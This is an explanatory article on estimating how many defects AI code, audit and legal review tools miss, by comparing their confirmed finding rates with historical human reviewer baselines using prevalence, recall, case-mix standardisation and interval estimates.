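# Checking AI review tools against the rate at which human reviewers found defects

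## What a finding rate measures and why missed defects stay invisible

An AI review tool reads software code, audit evidence or legal documents and reports the defects or relevant items it finds. Organisations use such tools for work that people used to do by hand, such as checking another programmer's change before it goes live, reading contracts for an audit or sorting documents for a lawsuit. The tools are hard to check because a person can look at a reported problem and decide whether it is real, but has no report to look at when the tool misses a problem.

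Suppose a tool reads 1,000 items and reports a problem in 40 of them. It may have done a decent job if 45 of the items contained a defect, but if 400 did, it missed at least 360 of them. The tool could report the same 40 items in both cases, so its list alone doesn't show how many defects it missed. One proposal is to compare the tool's finding rate with that of past human reviewers. If reviewers found problems in 8% of such items over the past few years and the tool finds them in 3%, the gap needs an explanation. How much the comparison can show depends on what goes into a finding rate.

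### The four quantities and how they fit together

If a panel of experts with unlimited time later checked all 1,000 items and determined which ones contain a defect, the results might look like this.

| | Defect present | No defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool reports a problem | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Tool reports nothing | 70 | 890 | 960 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *defect rate*, which statisticians call prevalence, is the share of items that contain a defect, whether or not anyone finds it (100 of 1,000, or 10%). *Recall*, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of the defects present that the tool finds (30 of 100, or 30%). *Precision* is the share of the tool's reports that are real (30 of 40, or 75%). The *finding rate* is the share of items with at least one confirmed finding (30 of 1,000, or 3%). Some organisations count confirmed findings per item instead. The two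 versions can differ, because a large code change with seven confirmed findings adds one to the first count and seven to the second.

Without the panel, the organisation still learns that 30 of the 40 reports are real and 10 are not, because someone has to deal with them. This gives it the top row. For the second row, it knows only the total of 960, not that 70 of those items are defective and 890 are sound. It can therefore calculate precision, which uses only the top row, but not recall or the defect rate, which depend on how the second row splits.

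One line of arithmetic connects the quantities:

reported rate = defect rate × recall + false alarms

False alarms here are wrong reports as a share of all items. In the table, the finding rate of 4% equals the defect rate (10%) times recall (30%), plus false alarms (1%). Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive this identity for medical tests by noting that every positive result comes from either a true case or a healthy person wrongly flagged. They write false alarms as the share of sound items multiplied by the chance of flagging a sound item (in the table, 90% × 1.1%). If people check every report and correctly throw out the wrong ones, the false-alarm term disappears, and the finding rate is the defect rate times recall.

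Even with the confirmation step, the finding rate is the product of two unknowns, the defect rate and recall. A finding rate of 3% fits a defect rate of 4.5% with recall of two-thirds, 10% with 30%, or 40% with 7.5%. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) points out that without the confirmation step, the model has three unknowns and the data still provide only one number.

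Epidemiologists use outside information to solve this problem. If they know how often a test catches true cases and how often it flags healthy people, they can rearrange the identity to recover the true rate. Edwards and colleagues do this for a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive on a rapid HIV test, an observed rate of 5.3%. A separate validation study implied that the test catches 94.1% of infections and correctly clears 96.9% of uninfected people. The corrected rate is 2.4%, less than half the observed rate, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. About four-fifths of the variance arises because the validation study measured false alarms in only 32 uninfected people. An organisation that checks its review tool against a few dozen items will have the same problem.

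A team usually also wants to calculate recall from the finding rate, but that requires the defect rate, which it doesn't know. Using the vendor's recall figure instead is risky. Lewis and Torgerson stress that a diagnostic test's accuracy depends on the population being tested, and they advise "considerable caution" with manufacturers' figures. Similarly, the recall a vendor measured on public code may not hold for a bank's payment system.

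### Why precision is the figure that people publish

Developers of review tools have practical reasons to focus on precision. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a code review tool with more than 12,000 weekly users at ByteDance. One model proposes comments on a code change, a second deletes those it classes as wrong, and at best 75.0% of the remaining comments are correct. The team put precision ahead of recall because developers who get too many comments stop reading any of them, and because early wrong comments make users lose trust in the tool. Measuring recall would also have taken a great deal of human effort, and many defects surface only after long use in production. The team's other main measure, the "outdated rate", is how often developers later changed the lines that the tool had flagged (26.7% for Go code). Like precision, it is based only on comments the tool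 made, so it cannot show what the tool missed.

*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI-written software tests. Engineers can measure precision directly, but they can only estimate recall, either by planting faults or by counting the faults that leak into production. The leak count gives only a lower bound on the misses. The paper adds that low precision can lead engineers to abandon a tool, whereas low recall is "less risky to deployment". The risk here is that engineers will stop using the tool, and people who depend on the code may judge low recall differently.

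A filter that deletes doubtful reports can make a review tool worse without anyone noticing. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) explains that if the filter tends to delete wrong reports, precision rises, and the real defects deleted with them appear nowhere in the output. In the table above, a filter that removed 9 of the 10 false alarms and 15 of the 30 real findings would cut recall from 30% to 15%, but a dashboard that shows only precision would show an improvement from 75% to 94%.

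A tool's comments can be mostly useful even if it finds few of the defects, and the reverse is also possible. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports that 78.0% of comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial tool, were useful, although the tool detected only 8.1% of known defects. Lewis and Torgerson describe the opposite case, a blood test for tuberculosis in cattle that catches 90.9% of infected animals. In a herd where fewer than 1% are infected, only about 20% of the animals it flags would have the disease.

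### What the comparison with human reviewers proposes

Comparing a tool's finding rate with that of past reviewers is an attempt to estimate its recall without examining every item. Suppose the earlier reviewers confirmed findings in 8% of items when 10% contained a defect, so their recall was 80%. If the work has stayed the same, a finding rate of 3% means the tool's recall is 30%, which is a serious problem for the organisation.

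But a tool with the full 80% recall would also produce a 3% finding rate if the defect rate had dropped to 3.75%, perhaps because programmers now run better tests before submitting anything. The 8% may also be too high. If the old reviewers logged matters of taste as problems and nobody confirmed them, five of those eight points could be false alarms, which would eliminate the gap. A steady finding rate doesn't show that recall is steady either. If recall halves from 60% to 30% while the defect rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the finding rate stays at 3%. How narrowly an organisation can bound recall from a gap depends on what else it knows about the work and the people who did it.

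In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a review tool for pull requests, the bundles of code changes that programmers submit for approval. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 16% of the company's own pull requests drew substantive review comments before the tool arrived, and 54% do now. An increase that large suggests that the old process left many problems unmentioned, but the evidence is weakened by a 200% rise in code output per engineer over a year, which changed the reviewers' workload. Engineers mark under 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect, though some may ignore a wrong finding rather than take the trouble to mark it. Anthropic gave no figure for recall, the share of defects that the tool catches, and a 54% comment rate is compatible with catching almost all of them or missing many.

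The same announcement shows how much the finding rate depends on *case mix*, the make-up of the work under review. The tool had findings on 84% of pull requests of more than 1,000 lines and on 31% of those under 50 lines. At those rates, a team whose pull requests were one-fifth large and four-fifths small would see findings on about 42% of them. A team with an even split would see findings on 57.5%, even if the tool's recall was the same for both teams.

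### How little organisations measure at present

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, examined how the six largest audit firms there (BDO, Deloitte, EY, Forvis Mazars, KPMG and PwC) approve and maintain the automated tools their audit teams use. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (June 2025) found that all six tested their centrally approved tools before release. After release, they mostly monitored the more widely used tools, chiefly to count how many teams were using them, typically for licensing. There was "no formal monitoring" to quantify the tools' effect on audit quality. Most firms re-approved a tool only when somebody changed it, and this would not catch a fall in recall caused by a change in the work.

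The finding covers all kinds of automated tools, many of them conventional data analytics. It describes the situation in 2024, when the firms were using generative AI only for aids such as chatbots and the FRC understood that they planned to develop their monitoring. A tool may work well without monitoring, but a firm would have struggled to tell from its own records whether the tool was missing defects.

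In March 2026 the FRC followed up with guidance on generative AI and on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out several steps towards a goal with some autonomy. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes it as the first such guidance from any audit regulator, and says it codifies good practice rather than responding to known failures. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) lists omissions among five kinds of deficient output. It treats output testing as an important part of approving a tool, but suggests only that monitoring for patterns of failure "may provide valuable information", and lists reasons why a firm "may choose" to reapprove a tool. Firms use their professional judgement to decide how much of this to do, and the human auditor remains accountable for the result.

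Two worked examples in the guidance show that some of a tool's misses are easier to notice than others. In one, a tool summarises the minutes of board meetings, and the auditor must also read the minutes to confirm that the summary is complete, so there is a fair chance of noticing an omission. In the other, a tool scores a client's contracts for the risk of misstated revenue, and auditors test those that score above a threshold. By default nobody reviews the scores contract by contract. The hypothetical firm relies on the tool's performance in earlier testing as "a good proxy" for its performance in use, compares the tool with other ways of choosing risky contracts, and tells staff to stay alert for signs of trouble among the contracts it left out. A risky contract with a low score could still go through the whole procedure untested.

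AI systems now often review code written by AI. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. In the survey, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, though 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it enters the codebase. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool, sponsored the survey, so the exact percentages warrant some caution.

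In the survey, about 74% of respondents said that a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags, which checks the tool's precision. Only 22% said that their organisations track escaped defects, the ones that reach production, and 24% said that theirs track no review metrics at all. Two-thirds also reported that pull requests have grown since they adopted AI coding tools, so the pull requests that humans reviewed earlier may not resemble those the tool reviews now.

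### Checks that can supply the missing information

Each available check is meant either to provide information about the 960 items in the table's second row or to work without it. An organisation can compare the tool's finding rate with a *human baseline*, the rate of its earlier reviewers on comparable work, and ask what any gap could mean. It can plot the tool's rate over time on a *control chart*, with limits that chance alone would rarely cross. It can run the tool on old work whose defects people already know (*replay*), or plant known defects in work and measure the share that a reviewer finds (*seeding*). *Capture-recapture* estimates the total number of defects from the overlap between independent reviewers. People can also re-review a sample of what the tool passed to measure *elusion*, the share of passed items that are actually defective or relevant, which is 70 of 960, or 7.3%,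 in the table.

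## Building the baseline from past human reviews

Most organisations already have records they can use to build a human baseline, such as old pull-request comments, audit working papers or sets of documents labelled by lawyers. To turn these records into a finding rate, an organisation has to choose a unit (such as a code change), decide what counts as a finding and how severe it is, remove duplicates and style remarks, and keep only confirmed findings. It then splits the results by type of case and calculates an uncertainty interval for each rate. The running example is a software team with 2,400 past code changes, of which 192 (8%) had at least one confirmed defect.

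### Choosing the unit

A defect rate is the number of defects found divided by the number of units reviewed. In code review, the unit can be a chunk of code, a file, a commit (one saved set of edits) or a whole pull request, according to Khan, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*. Older research often counts defects per thousand lines. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) cites an IBM system on which inspections found 38 defects per thousand lines and unit tests found 8. Auditors can use the audit file as the unit. In lawsuits, the usual unit is the record, which for email means a message and its attachments, according to Oard, Baron and colleagues (2010) in *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*.

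The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. The team in the example has 1,600 small changes, of which 4% had a confirmed defect, and 800 large ones, of which 16% did. Suppose the small changes average 40 lines, the large ones average 400, and each defective change contains one defect. The small changes then have 1.0 defects per thousand lines and the large ones 0.4, so the small changes have a lower defect rate per change but a higher one per line. Either unit can work, but the tool's rate has to use the same one as the human rate.

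The denominator should include every change that people reviewed, even if nobody commented on it. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark for AI review agents from the history of open-source projects. For the bugs that reviewers caught, it draws only on merged pull requests with at least one review thread. That makes sense for finding test cases, but a team that calculated its finding rate this way would exclude most of its clean changes and get a rate that is too high. It would also leave out changes that were abandoned after review, perhaps in some cases because a reviewer found a serious defect.

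### Deciding what counts as a finding

Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, identify three definitions of "defect" in code review research. The narrowest covers only problems that make the system fail or produce unsatisfactory results when it runs. A broader one covers any incorrect code, whether or not it causes a failure. The broadest covers any deviation from quality, such as a badly named variable.

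Mäntylä and Lassenius used the broadest definition of a defect to study nine reviews at a software company, which turned up 388 defects, and 23 reviews by students, which turned up 371. About 75% of the defects didn't affect what the software visibly does but made the code harder to understand or change. The researchers call these evolvability defects. In the company's reviews, only about 20% of the findings were functional defects, which can make the software fail. That figure may be slightly high, because the researchers classed a finding as functional when they weren't sure and couldn't ask the code's author.

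Other researchers found similar proportions. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* classified over 1,400 changes made during code review in two projects, and about three-quarters concerned maintainability. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs* (Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, 2015) reports that only about 15% of review comments at Microsoft pointed to a possible defect, and that at least half concerned long-term maintainability.

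How a team defines a defect can therefore change the baseline several-fold. An earlier study by Siy and Votta, which Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, covered 130 inspection sessions and classed 18% of the findings as functional defects, 60% as evolvability defects and 22% as false positives. If a team's reviewers raised 100 points in those proportions, the baseline would be 100 with no filtering, 78 without the false positives, and 18 with functional defects alone. If the team used the baseline of 78, a tool that reported all 18 functional defects and nothing else would appear to miss 77% of what reviewers had found.

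Each finding also needs a severity, preferably based on its consequences (for example, whether it would corrupt data, break a feature or only slow down the next programmer). The team can then calculate a separate rate for serious defects, which are the worst ones for a tool to miss. Two people should label a sample independently to see how repeatable the labels are. When Mäntylä and Lassenius did this for 95 defects, they agreed on the type for 82%.

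### From review comments to confirmed findings

Yang and colleagues show how much of a review history must be filtered out. They started with 1,436,120 review threads. Simple rules removed comments that were very short, came from bots or the change's own author, concerned files other than source code, or were rejected, which left 472,039 threads. They sampled 8,639 of these, spread evenly over each project's history. A language model then removed remarks about style, naming, tests and refactoring, and concerns that the replies had cleared up or declined. This left 865 bugs, about one for every ten sampled threads.

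The researchers also checked 40 randomly chosen bugs from their finished collection by hand. In 37 cases (92.5%), the report described a concrete defect that a reviewer could have detected from the available context. If the same proportion held in the running example, about 14 of the 192 defective changes would not belong in the count, and the finding rate would be 7.4% rather than 8%. A team should do a similar check, which takes perhaps a day or two, before relying on the baseline.

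Duplicates are a problem when the rate counts individual defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used data from inspections of requirements documents, where one defect could show up in several places and two inspectors could describe it differently. Two people merged the inspectors' lists before anyone counted the defects. If the rate is the share of changes with at least one finding, as in the running example, duplicates within a change don't affect it.

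Confirmation is harder to define. The easiest sign to check is whether the author changed the code after the comment, but Yang and colleagues note that authors accept some minor remarks for social reasons. Authors' opinions of comments also depend on who wrote them. At Microsoft, authors considered 33% of comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, compared with about 67% when the reviewer was looking at it for the third time. It's safer for someone other than the reviewer and the author to decide whether a comment describes a real defect, at least when the reported defect is serious.

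Legal review has the same problem. Oard and colleagues describe a 2008 exercise in which research teams searched for documents relevant to a fictitious lawsuit, and volunteers judged samples of the documents. The teams appealed 966 of the 13,500 judgments to a person playing the senior lawyer, who overturned 762 (79%). The teams chose which judgments to appeal, so the error rate among the rest was probably much lower. But at least 5.6% of all the original judgments (762 of 13,500) were wrong by the senior lawyer's standard.

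Defects found after a change went live belong on a separate list. Reviewers missed them, so adding them to the baseline would overstate the rate at which reviewers found defects. They are useful later as known defects for testing the tool.

The baseline should also end before the team adopts the tool, because people review differently once they see a tool's comments. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of programs with planted problems. Those who started from a ChatGPT review found more low-severity issues, but there was no significant difference for more severe ones. A baseline that includes such reviews partly measures the tool, so it is hard to keep a baseline current after adoption.

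### Adjusting for case mix

The team in the example splits its history by the size of the change.

| | Past changes | With a confirmed defect | Finding rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes | 1,600 | 64 | 4% | 3.1% to 5.1% |
| Large changes | 800 | 128 | 16% | 13.6% to 18.7% |
| All changes | 2,400 | 192 | 8% | 7.0% to 9.2% |

Two-thirds of the past changes were small. Suppose that the team now breaks its work into smaller pieces, so that 80% of new changes are small. To find the rate that the earlier reviewers would have had on this new mix, multiply each group's old finding rate by its share of the new work and add up the results:

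expected rate = (80% × 4%) + (20% × 16%) = 6.4%

Epidemiologists call this direct standardisation. If the tool has findings on 6.4% of the new changes, it matches the rate expected from the old reviewers, and the fall from 8% is not evidence of lower recall. The adjustment can also show a gap that the raw rates don't show. If half of the new changes were large, the expected rate would be 10%, and a tool that stayed at 8% would be two percentage points short.

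Briand and colleagues pointed out in 2001 that comparing an inspection with the historical average is reliable only if defects are about equally dense in everything that people inspect. Splitting by case mix is meant to produce groups in which the density is roughly constant.

The best features to split by are those that affect how many defects the work contains or how many of them people find. Size is one, since Czerwonka and colleagues found that the share of useful comments drops noticeably once a review covers 20 or more changed files. The type of change, its author and the risk of the system it touches are also good candidates.

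The baseline also depends on who did the reviews. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* cites work by Porter and colleagues, who concluded that reviewers' expertise was the best predictor of how many defects a review finds. If two experts did most of the past reviews, the baseline mainly reflects how often those two found defects, and the organisation should know that before it judges a tool against it.

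Some new work has no counterpart in the past reviews. A team whose programmers began using AI coding tools last year may have thousands of AI-written changes but no record of how many defects people find in them without a tool's help. The old rate for human-written changes of the same size is only a guess at the rate for AI-written ones, so the team should report this group separately. The adjustment also can't account for unrecorded differences. If today's small changes are simpler than the old ones, for example, the expected rate of 4% is too high for them.

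### Putting an interval on each rate

The count of 192 defective changes is partly luck, and another 2,400 changes from the same team might have produced 175 or 210. The table uses the Wilson interval, a standard formula for the range of true rates that fit an observed share. Yang and colleagues use it for their 37 valid bugs out of 40 and get a range of 80.1% to 97.4%. The simpler textbook formula, which adds and subtracts the same margin, would give an upper limit above 100% here.

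The expected rate of 6.4% combines two uncertain rates, so it also has an interval, from about 5.5% to 7.3%. A tool with a rate of 6% would therefore be no cause for concern. The tool's own rate is uncertain too, especially over a short period, which is why control charts have control limits.

Every additional split widens the intervals. If the team divided its history into twelve groups of 200 changes, a group with 16 defective changes would still have a rate of 8%, but its interval would run from 5.0% to 12.6%. With a few thousand past changes, splitting by only two or three features usually makes sense.

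These intervals also assume that the changes are independent. In practice, one careless author may account for a dozen defects and one strict reviewer for a third of the findings, so the real uncertainty is larger. The intervals don't account for wrong labels either, so the drop from 8% to 7.4% in the earlier calculation would be in addition to the uncertainty they show.

### How many defects human reviewers find

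A baseline built from past reviews includes only the defects that reviewers found, and reviewers miss many. *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) collected published figures on software inspections, which are formal reviews in which several people read the same document or code and usually meet to discuss it. For code inspections, the share of defects found ranged from 19% to 70%, with 57% as the most likely value. The 19% figure comes from a Hewlett-Packard project and covers only defects that testing could also have found.

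These figures probably make inspections look better than they were. Nobody knows how many defects a real program contains, so companies usually divide the number inspectors found by the number known at the end of testing or after some months of use. If inspectors found 57 of 100 known defects and another 30 were never found, their recall was 44%. Briand and colleagues add that companies with disappointing results may not have published them.

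Wagner (2006), in *A Literature Survey of the Software Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, covers a wider set of studies and reports a mean of 34% and a median of 30%. His results range from 8.5% to 92.7%, but these extremes aren't typical of a single ordinary review. Readers using a checklist found 8.5% in the first two hours of an experiment, while the 92.7% figure combines two sets of inspections of the space shuttle's software. More ordinary results include an average of 45.2% in one set of experiments and 25% to 34% in several others.

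One likely reason for the difference between 57% and 30% is that Wagner includes many controlled experiments. Researchers in these experiments usually know about every defect, so defects that every reviewer missed still count toward the total. The experiments also often measure one person reading alone, whereas a company's inspection may combine the findings of four or five people. For a team with one reviewer per change, the lower figures are probably the better guide, though most of this research predates today's quick online reviews.

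A study's counts of caught and missed defects may not be enough to calculate reviewers' recall. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) examined Chromium OS, Google's open-source operating system, and identified 516 reviews that caught a security defect and 239 security defects that escaped review. Dividing 516 by the total of 755 gives 68%, but this isn't the reviewers' recall. The researchers collected the two groups to compare them, finding the first through a keyword search of review comments and the second in a bug database. Neither search was designed to find every case, and both groups leave out defects that nobody has discovered.

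For the running example, the published figures allow a wide range of defect rates. The 8% finding rate implies that 14% of changes were defective if the old reviewers found 57% of the defective changes, and 27% if they found 30%. A tool that matches the baseline may therefore miss between 43% and 70% of the defective changes, as the old reviewers did. The baseline can show whether the tool does worse than those reviewers, but a match doesn't show that either is good at finding defects.

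### How often reviewers agree

Reviewers who look at the same work often reach different conclusions. Oard and colleagues describe a small consistency check in which a second assessor reread documents that the first had judged relevant to a legal request, and agreed on only 58% of them. A larger study used documents from the US government's investigation of Verizon's purchase of the telephone company MCI. Two new groups of reviewers reread 5,000 of the documents, and they agreed with the original review even less than is typical in such research exercises. Oard and colleagues say this makes it hard to draw clear conclusions about the automated systems in the study, because the researchers had scored them against the original reviewers' decisions.

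Two reviewers can have the same finding rate even if they disagree about individual items. Suppose each marks 100 of 1,000 documents as relevant, and 58 of those are the same. Both have a rate of 10%, but each passed over 42 documents that the other marked. Similarly, a tool could match the human rate while finding different defects.

Software maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, are inconsistent too. In an experiment published in March 2026, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each patch. They accepted only about 68% of them.

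Many of the rejections were close calls, since the maintainers considered about 85% of the patches to be at least 80% of the way to acceptance. They also worked without the automated tests that usually accompany a review, and a project's standards can change over the years. But if about a third of acceptable changes get a different verdict when reviewed again, a baseline built from requests for changes will depend heavily on who the reviewers were. This is another reason to count confirmed functional defects, which are less a matter of taste.

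The order of the files can affect which defects reviewers find. In *First Come First Served* (2022), developers reviewed a change with two planted bugs, and more of them found the bug that appeared first than the one that appeared last. For one of the bugs, the data were too weak to show that its position made the difference. Most participants didn't expect the order to affect them.

### Why people miss more when defects are rare

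Human recall also depends on the defect rate. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the *low-prevalence effect*. People who rarely found anything gave up on each image sooner.

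Reading code or contracts is slower and more deliberate than searching an image, so the size of the effect may be very different there. Some results from software inspections fit the same pattern. In two experiments in Wagner's survey, people inspected a document twice. The share of defects they found fell from 45.2% in the first round to 36.5% in the second in one experiment, and from 46% to 21% in the other. Fewer defects were left in the second round, but the rest were probably also harder to find, and we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed to the drop.

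If the effect applies to code review, finding rates exaggerate differences in the defect rate between periods. Suppose that 10% of a team's changes are defective and reviewers catch 80% of those, which gives a finding rate of 8%. Better testing then halves the defect rate to 5%, and the reviewers, who now see fewer defects, catch only 70%. The finding rate falls by more than half, to 3.5%. It would have been 4% if reviewers had still caught 80% of the defects.

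The effect also complicates the comparison between small and large changes. The reviewers in the running example had findings on 16% of large changes and 4% of small ones, a ratio of four to one. If their recall was 80% on the large changes and 60% on the small ones, the true defect rates were 20% and 6.7%, a ratio of three to one. The 4% is still the right baseline for small changes, because reviewers achieved that rate on them. But it's an easier standard for a tool to meet than the 16%, and a tool that only matches it would miss 40% of the defective small changes.

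### Rates from files that someone picked for inspection

Organisations that lack good records of their own may want to borrow a published rate, such as one from an audit regulator's inspection results. ICAEW's *FRC publishes annual audit firm inspection results* (2025), an article from a professional body for accountants in England and Wales, reports that five of the six largest firms achieved positive results on at least 90% of the audits the UK regulator inspected in that year's review. This does not establish that about one audit in ten at such a firm has a serious problem, or that a tool checking audit files should find roughly that many.

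However, the regulator chooses audits partly by risk, so its results are a poor estimate for ordinary files. It also grades the quality of an entire audit rather than counting defects in the evidence.

When inspectors favor high-risk files, their finding rate can be far higher than the defect rate across all files. In an invented example, a firm has 1,000 audit files, 200 high-risk and 800 ordinary. Defects are present in 15% of the high-risk files and 2.5% of the ordinary ones, so 50 files, or 5% of the total, are defective. An inspector who picks 80 high-risk files and 20 ordinary ones, and finds every defect in them, would expect a finding rate of 12.5%. A perfect tool that reads all 1,000 files would report 5%, and comparing the two rates would wrongly suggest that it misses 60% of the defects.

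If the inspector recorded which files were high-risk, the firm can correct for this as it does for case mix, by weighting each group's rate by its share of all files (20% × 15% + 80% × 2.5% = 5%). But the inspector has looked at only 20 ordinary files and may well have found nothing wrong. The Wilson interval for zero findings in 20 files runs from 0% to 16%, so the firm knows very little about four-fifths of its work. If the inspector chose files on a hunch without recording why, the firm has no weights to apply.

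A software team's own data can have the same problem. If programmers ask the security group to review a change only when it looks dangerous, the group's finding rate applies only to dangerous-looking changes. A tool that reviews every change should have a lower rate, but the team can't say how much lower unless someone has reviewed a random sample of the changes the security group never saw.

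## What a gap between the tool's rate and the human rate shows

Suppose the software team in the running example now uses a review tool. Before that, the team's human reviewers had confirmed findings in 8% of changes. The tool flags 6% of changes, and engineers who check the flagged changes find a real defect in 90% of them, so the tool's confirmed finding rate is 5.4%. The team can calculate the highest recall the tool could have from the 8% and 5.4% rates. To estimate how low the recall might be, it also has to make an assumption about the earlier reviewers.

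### The ceiling on the tool's recall

Human reviewers had confirmed findings in 8% of the old changes, so at least 8% of those changes were defective. If the new changes are comparable, at least 8% of them are defective. The tool caught defects in 5.4% of the new changes, so its recall is at most 5.4 ÷ 8, or 67.5%.

The same result follows from the identity that connects the quantities. Each confirmed rate is the defect rate times recall, so dividing one rate by the other cancels the unknown defect rate:

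tool's recall = human recall × (tool's confirmed rate ÷ human confirmed rate)

Human recall can't be higher than 100%, so the tool's recall can't be higher than the ratio of the two rates.

This ceiling is informative only when the tool's rate is lower than the human rate, in which case it can show that the tool's recall is low. An equal or higher rate can't show that recall is high. If the tool had confirmed findings in 8% of changes, matching the reviewers' rate, the ceiling would be 100%, which is true of any tool. At 12%, the tool would be catching one and a half times as many defective changes as the reviewers did, but if they caught only 20% of all defective changes, it would still catch only 30%.

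The calculation needs confirmed findings from both the tool and the human reviewers. If the team used the 6% of changes that the tool flagged, it would get a ceiling of 75%, which is too high. False alarms in the human baseline make the ceiling too low. If the human rate was 7.4% rather than 8%, the correct ceiling is 73%.

The tool and the human reviewers also need to use the same definition of a defect. If the reviewers used a broader definition, the calculated ceiling will be too low. If the tool reports kinds of defects that the reviewers never counted, the ceiling is still valid but higher than it needs to be.

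The mix of change sizes also affects the comparison. If 80% of the new changes are small, the rate expected from the old reviewers is 6.4%, and the ceiling rises to 84%.

Chance adds more uncertainty than a team might expect. Suppose the tool's 5.4% comes from 54 of 1,000 changes, and the human 8% from 192 of 2,400. The standard 95% interval for the ratio of two such rates runs from about 50% to 90%. The team can be fairly confident that the tool's recall is below 90%, but not that it's below 67.5%. If the tool had reviewed only 200 changes, with confirmed findings in 11, the interval would extend past 100%, and the gap could be due to chance alone.

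### Adding an assumption about human recall

Without any assumptions about the reviewers, recall could be as low as 5.4%, if every change were defective. Assuming a plausible range for human recall narrows the possible values considerably.

| Assumed human recall | Implied defect rate | Tool's recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 67.5% |
| 70% | 11.4% | 47% |
| 50% | 16% | 34% |
| 30% | 26.7% | 20% |

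If the old reviewers caught 50% to 70% of the defective changes, the tool catches about 34% to 47%. Some published estimates of human recall are below 50%, so the last row is realistic too.

Dividing the human rate by human recall is a simple case of the correction that Edwards and colleagues applied to HIV tests, which the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The full formula is:

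true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate here is the share of sound items that the test flags, which is zero for confirmed findings.

The full formula is useful if nobody confirmed the old findings. Suppose reviewers reported problems in 10% of changes, caught 60% of the defective ones and wrongly flagged 2% of the sound ones. The true defect rate is (10% − 2%) ÷ (60% − 2%), or 13.8%, and the tool's recall is 39%. If the reviewers wrongly flagged 5% of the sound changes, the defect rate is 9.1% and the tool's recall is 59%. Few teams know whether their old reviewers wrongly flagged 2% or 5% of sound changes, so a recall estimate based on unconfirmed findings is very uncertain. Dividing by 58% also magnifies sampling error. With 2,400 past changes, the standard error of the observed 10% is 0.6 percentage points, and that of the corrected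 13.8% is 1.1 points even if the 60% and 2% are exactly right.

Edwards and colleagues point out that the observed rate makes some combinations of accuracy figures impossible. For example, if a test flags 30% of all people but fewer than 30% of healthy people, it must flag at least 30% of true cases. They think the largest barrier to using the correction is perhaps the lack of suitable information about a test's accuracy.

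A team can use the same idea to check a vendor's claim. Suppose the vendor says that its tool catches 80% of defective changes. If the tool's confirmed rate is 5.4%, then 6.75% of the team's changes should be defective (5.4% divided by 0.8), but people confirmed defects in 8%. Either the tool does worse on this team's code than the vendor says, fewer of the team's changes are now defective, or the difference is due to chance.

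### Other reasons for a lower or higher rate

These calculations assume comparable work and consistent counting, so a team should consider what else could have changed the rate before concluding anything about recall.

| Tool's rate compared with the baseline | Possible reason | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Cleaner work | People who review new changes without the tool also find fewer defects than before |
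| Lower | Changed mix | The gap disappears when the team compares small changes with small ones and large with large |
| Lower | Stricter definition | The baseline falls when someone relabels the old findings under the new rules |
| Lower | Lost recall | People who review new changes without the tool find about as many defects as before |
| Higher | Worse work | People who review new changes without the tool find more defects than before |
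| Higher | False alarms | Engineers reject a larger share of the findings |
| Higher | Trivial findings | The rate of serious findings hasn't risen |
| Higher | Better recall | The tool finds serious defects in old changes that reviewers had passed |

The most useful evidence is a random sample of new changes that people review in the old way, without seeing the tool's comments. This directly measures the current human rate, which the baseline only predicts, but the sample has to be large. If people find defects in 24 of 300 changes (8%), the 95% interval is 5.4% to 11.6%. If they find defects in 15 of 300 (5%), it is 3.1% to 8.1%. These intervals overlap so much that a sample of 300 may be too small to show whether new changes have fewer defects than old ones.

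Defects that escape into production are easier to count. When the tool finds fewer defects, a fall in escaped defects means the work has probably improved, while a rise suggests that the tool's recall has fallen. But defects can take months to surface, and they surface sooner in heavily used software.

A gap can reflect a change in the mix of code under review, including the size of the changes. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) used an automated code checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by five AI coding agents. Some agents appeared to introduce more problems than others, but the differences largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much code each fix changed. Comparing raw counts would mostly have measured the size of the fixes.

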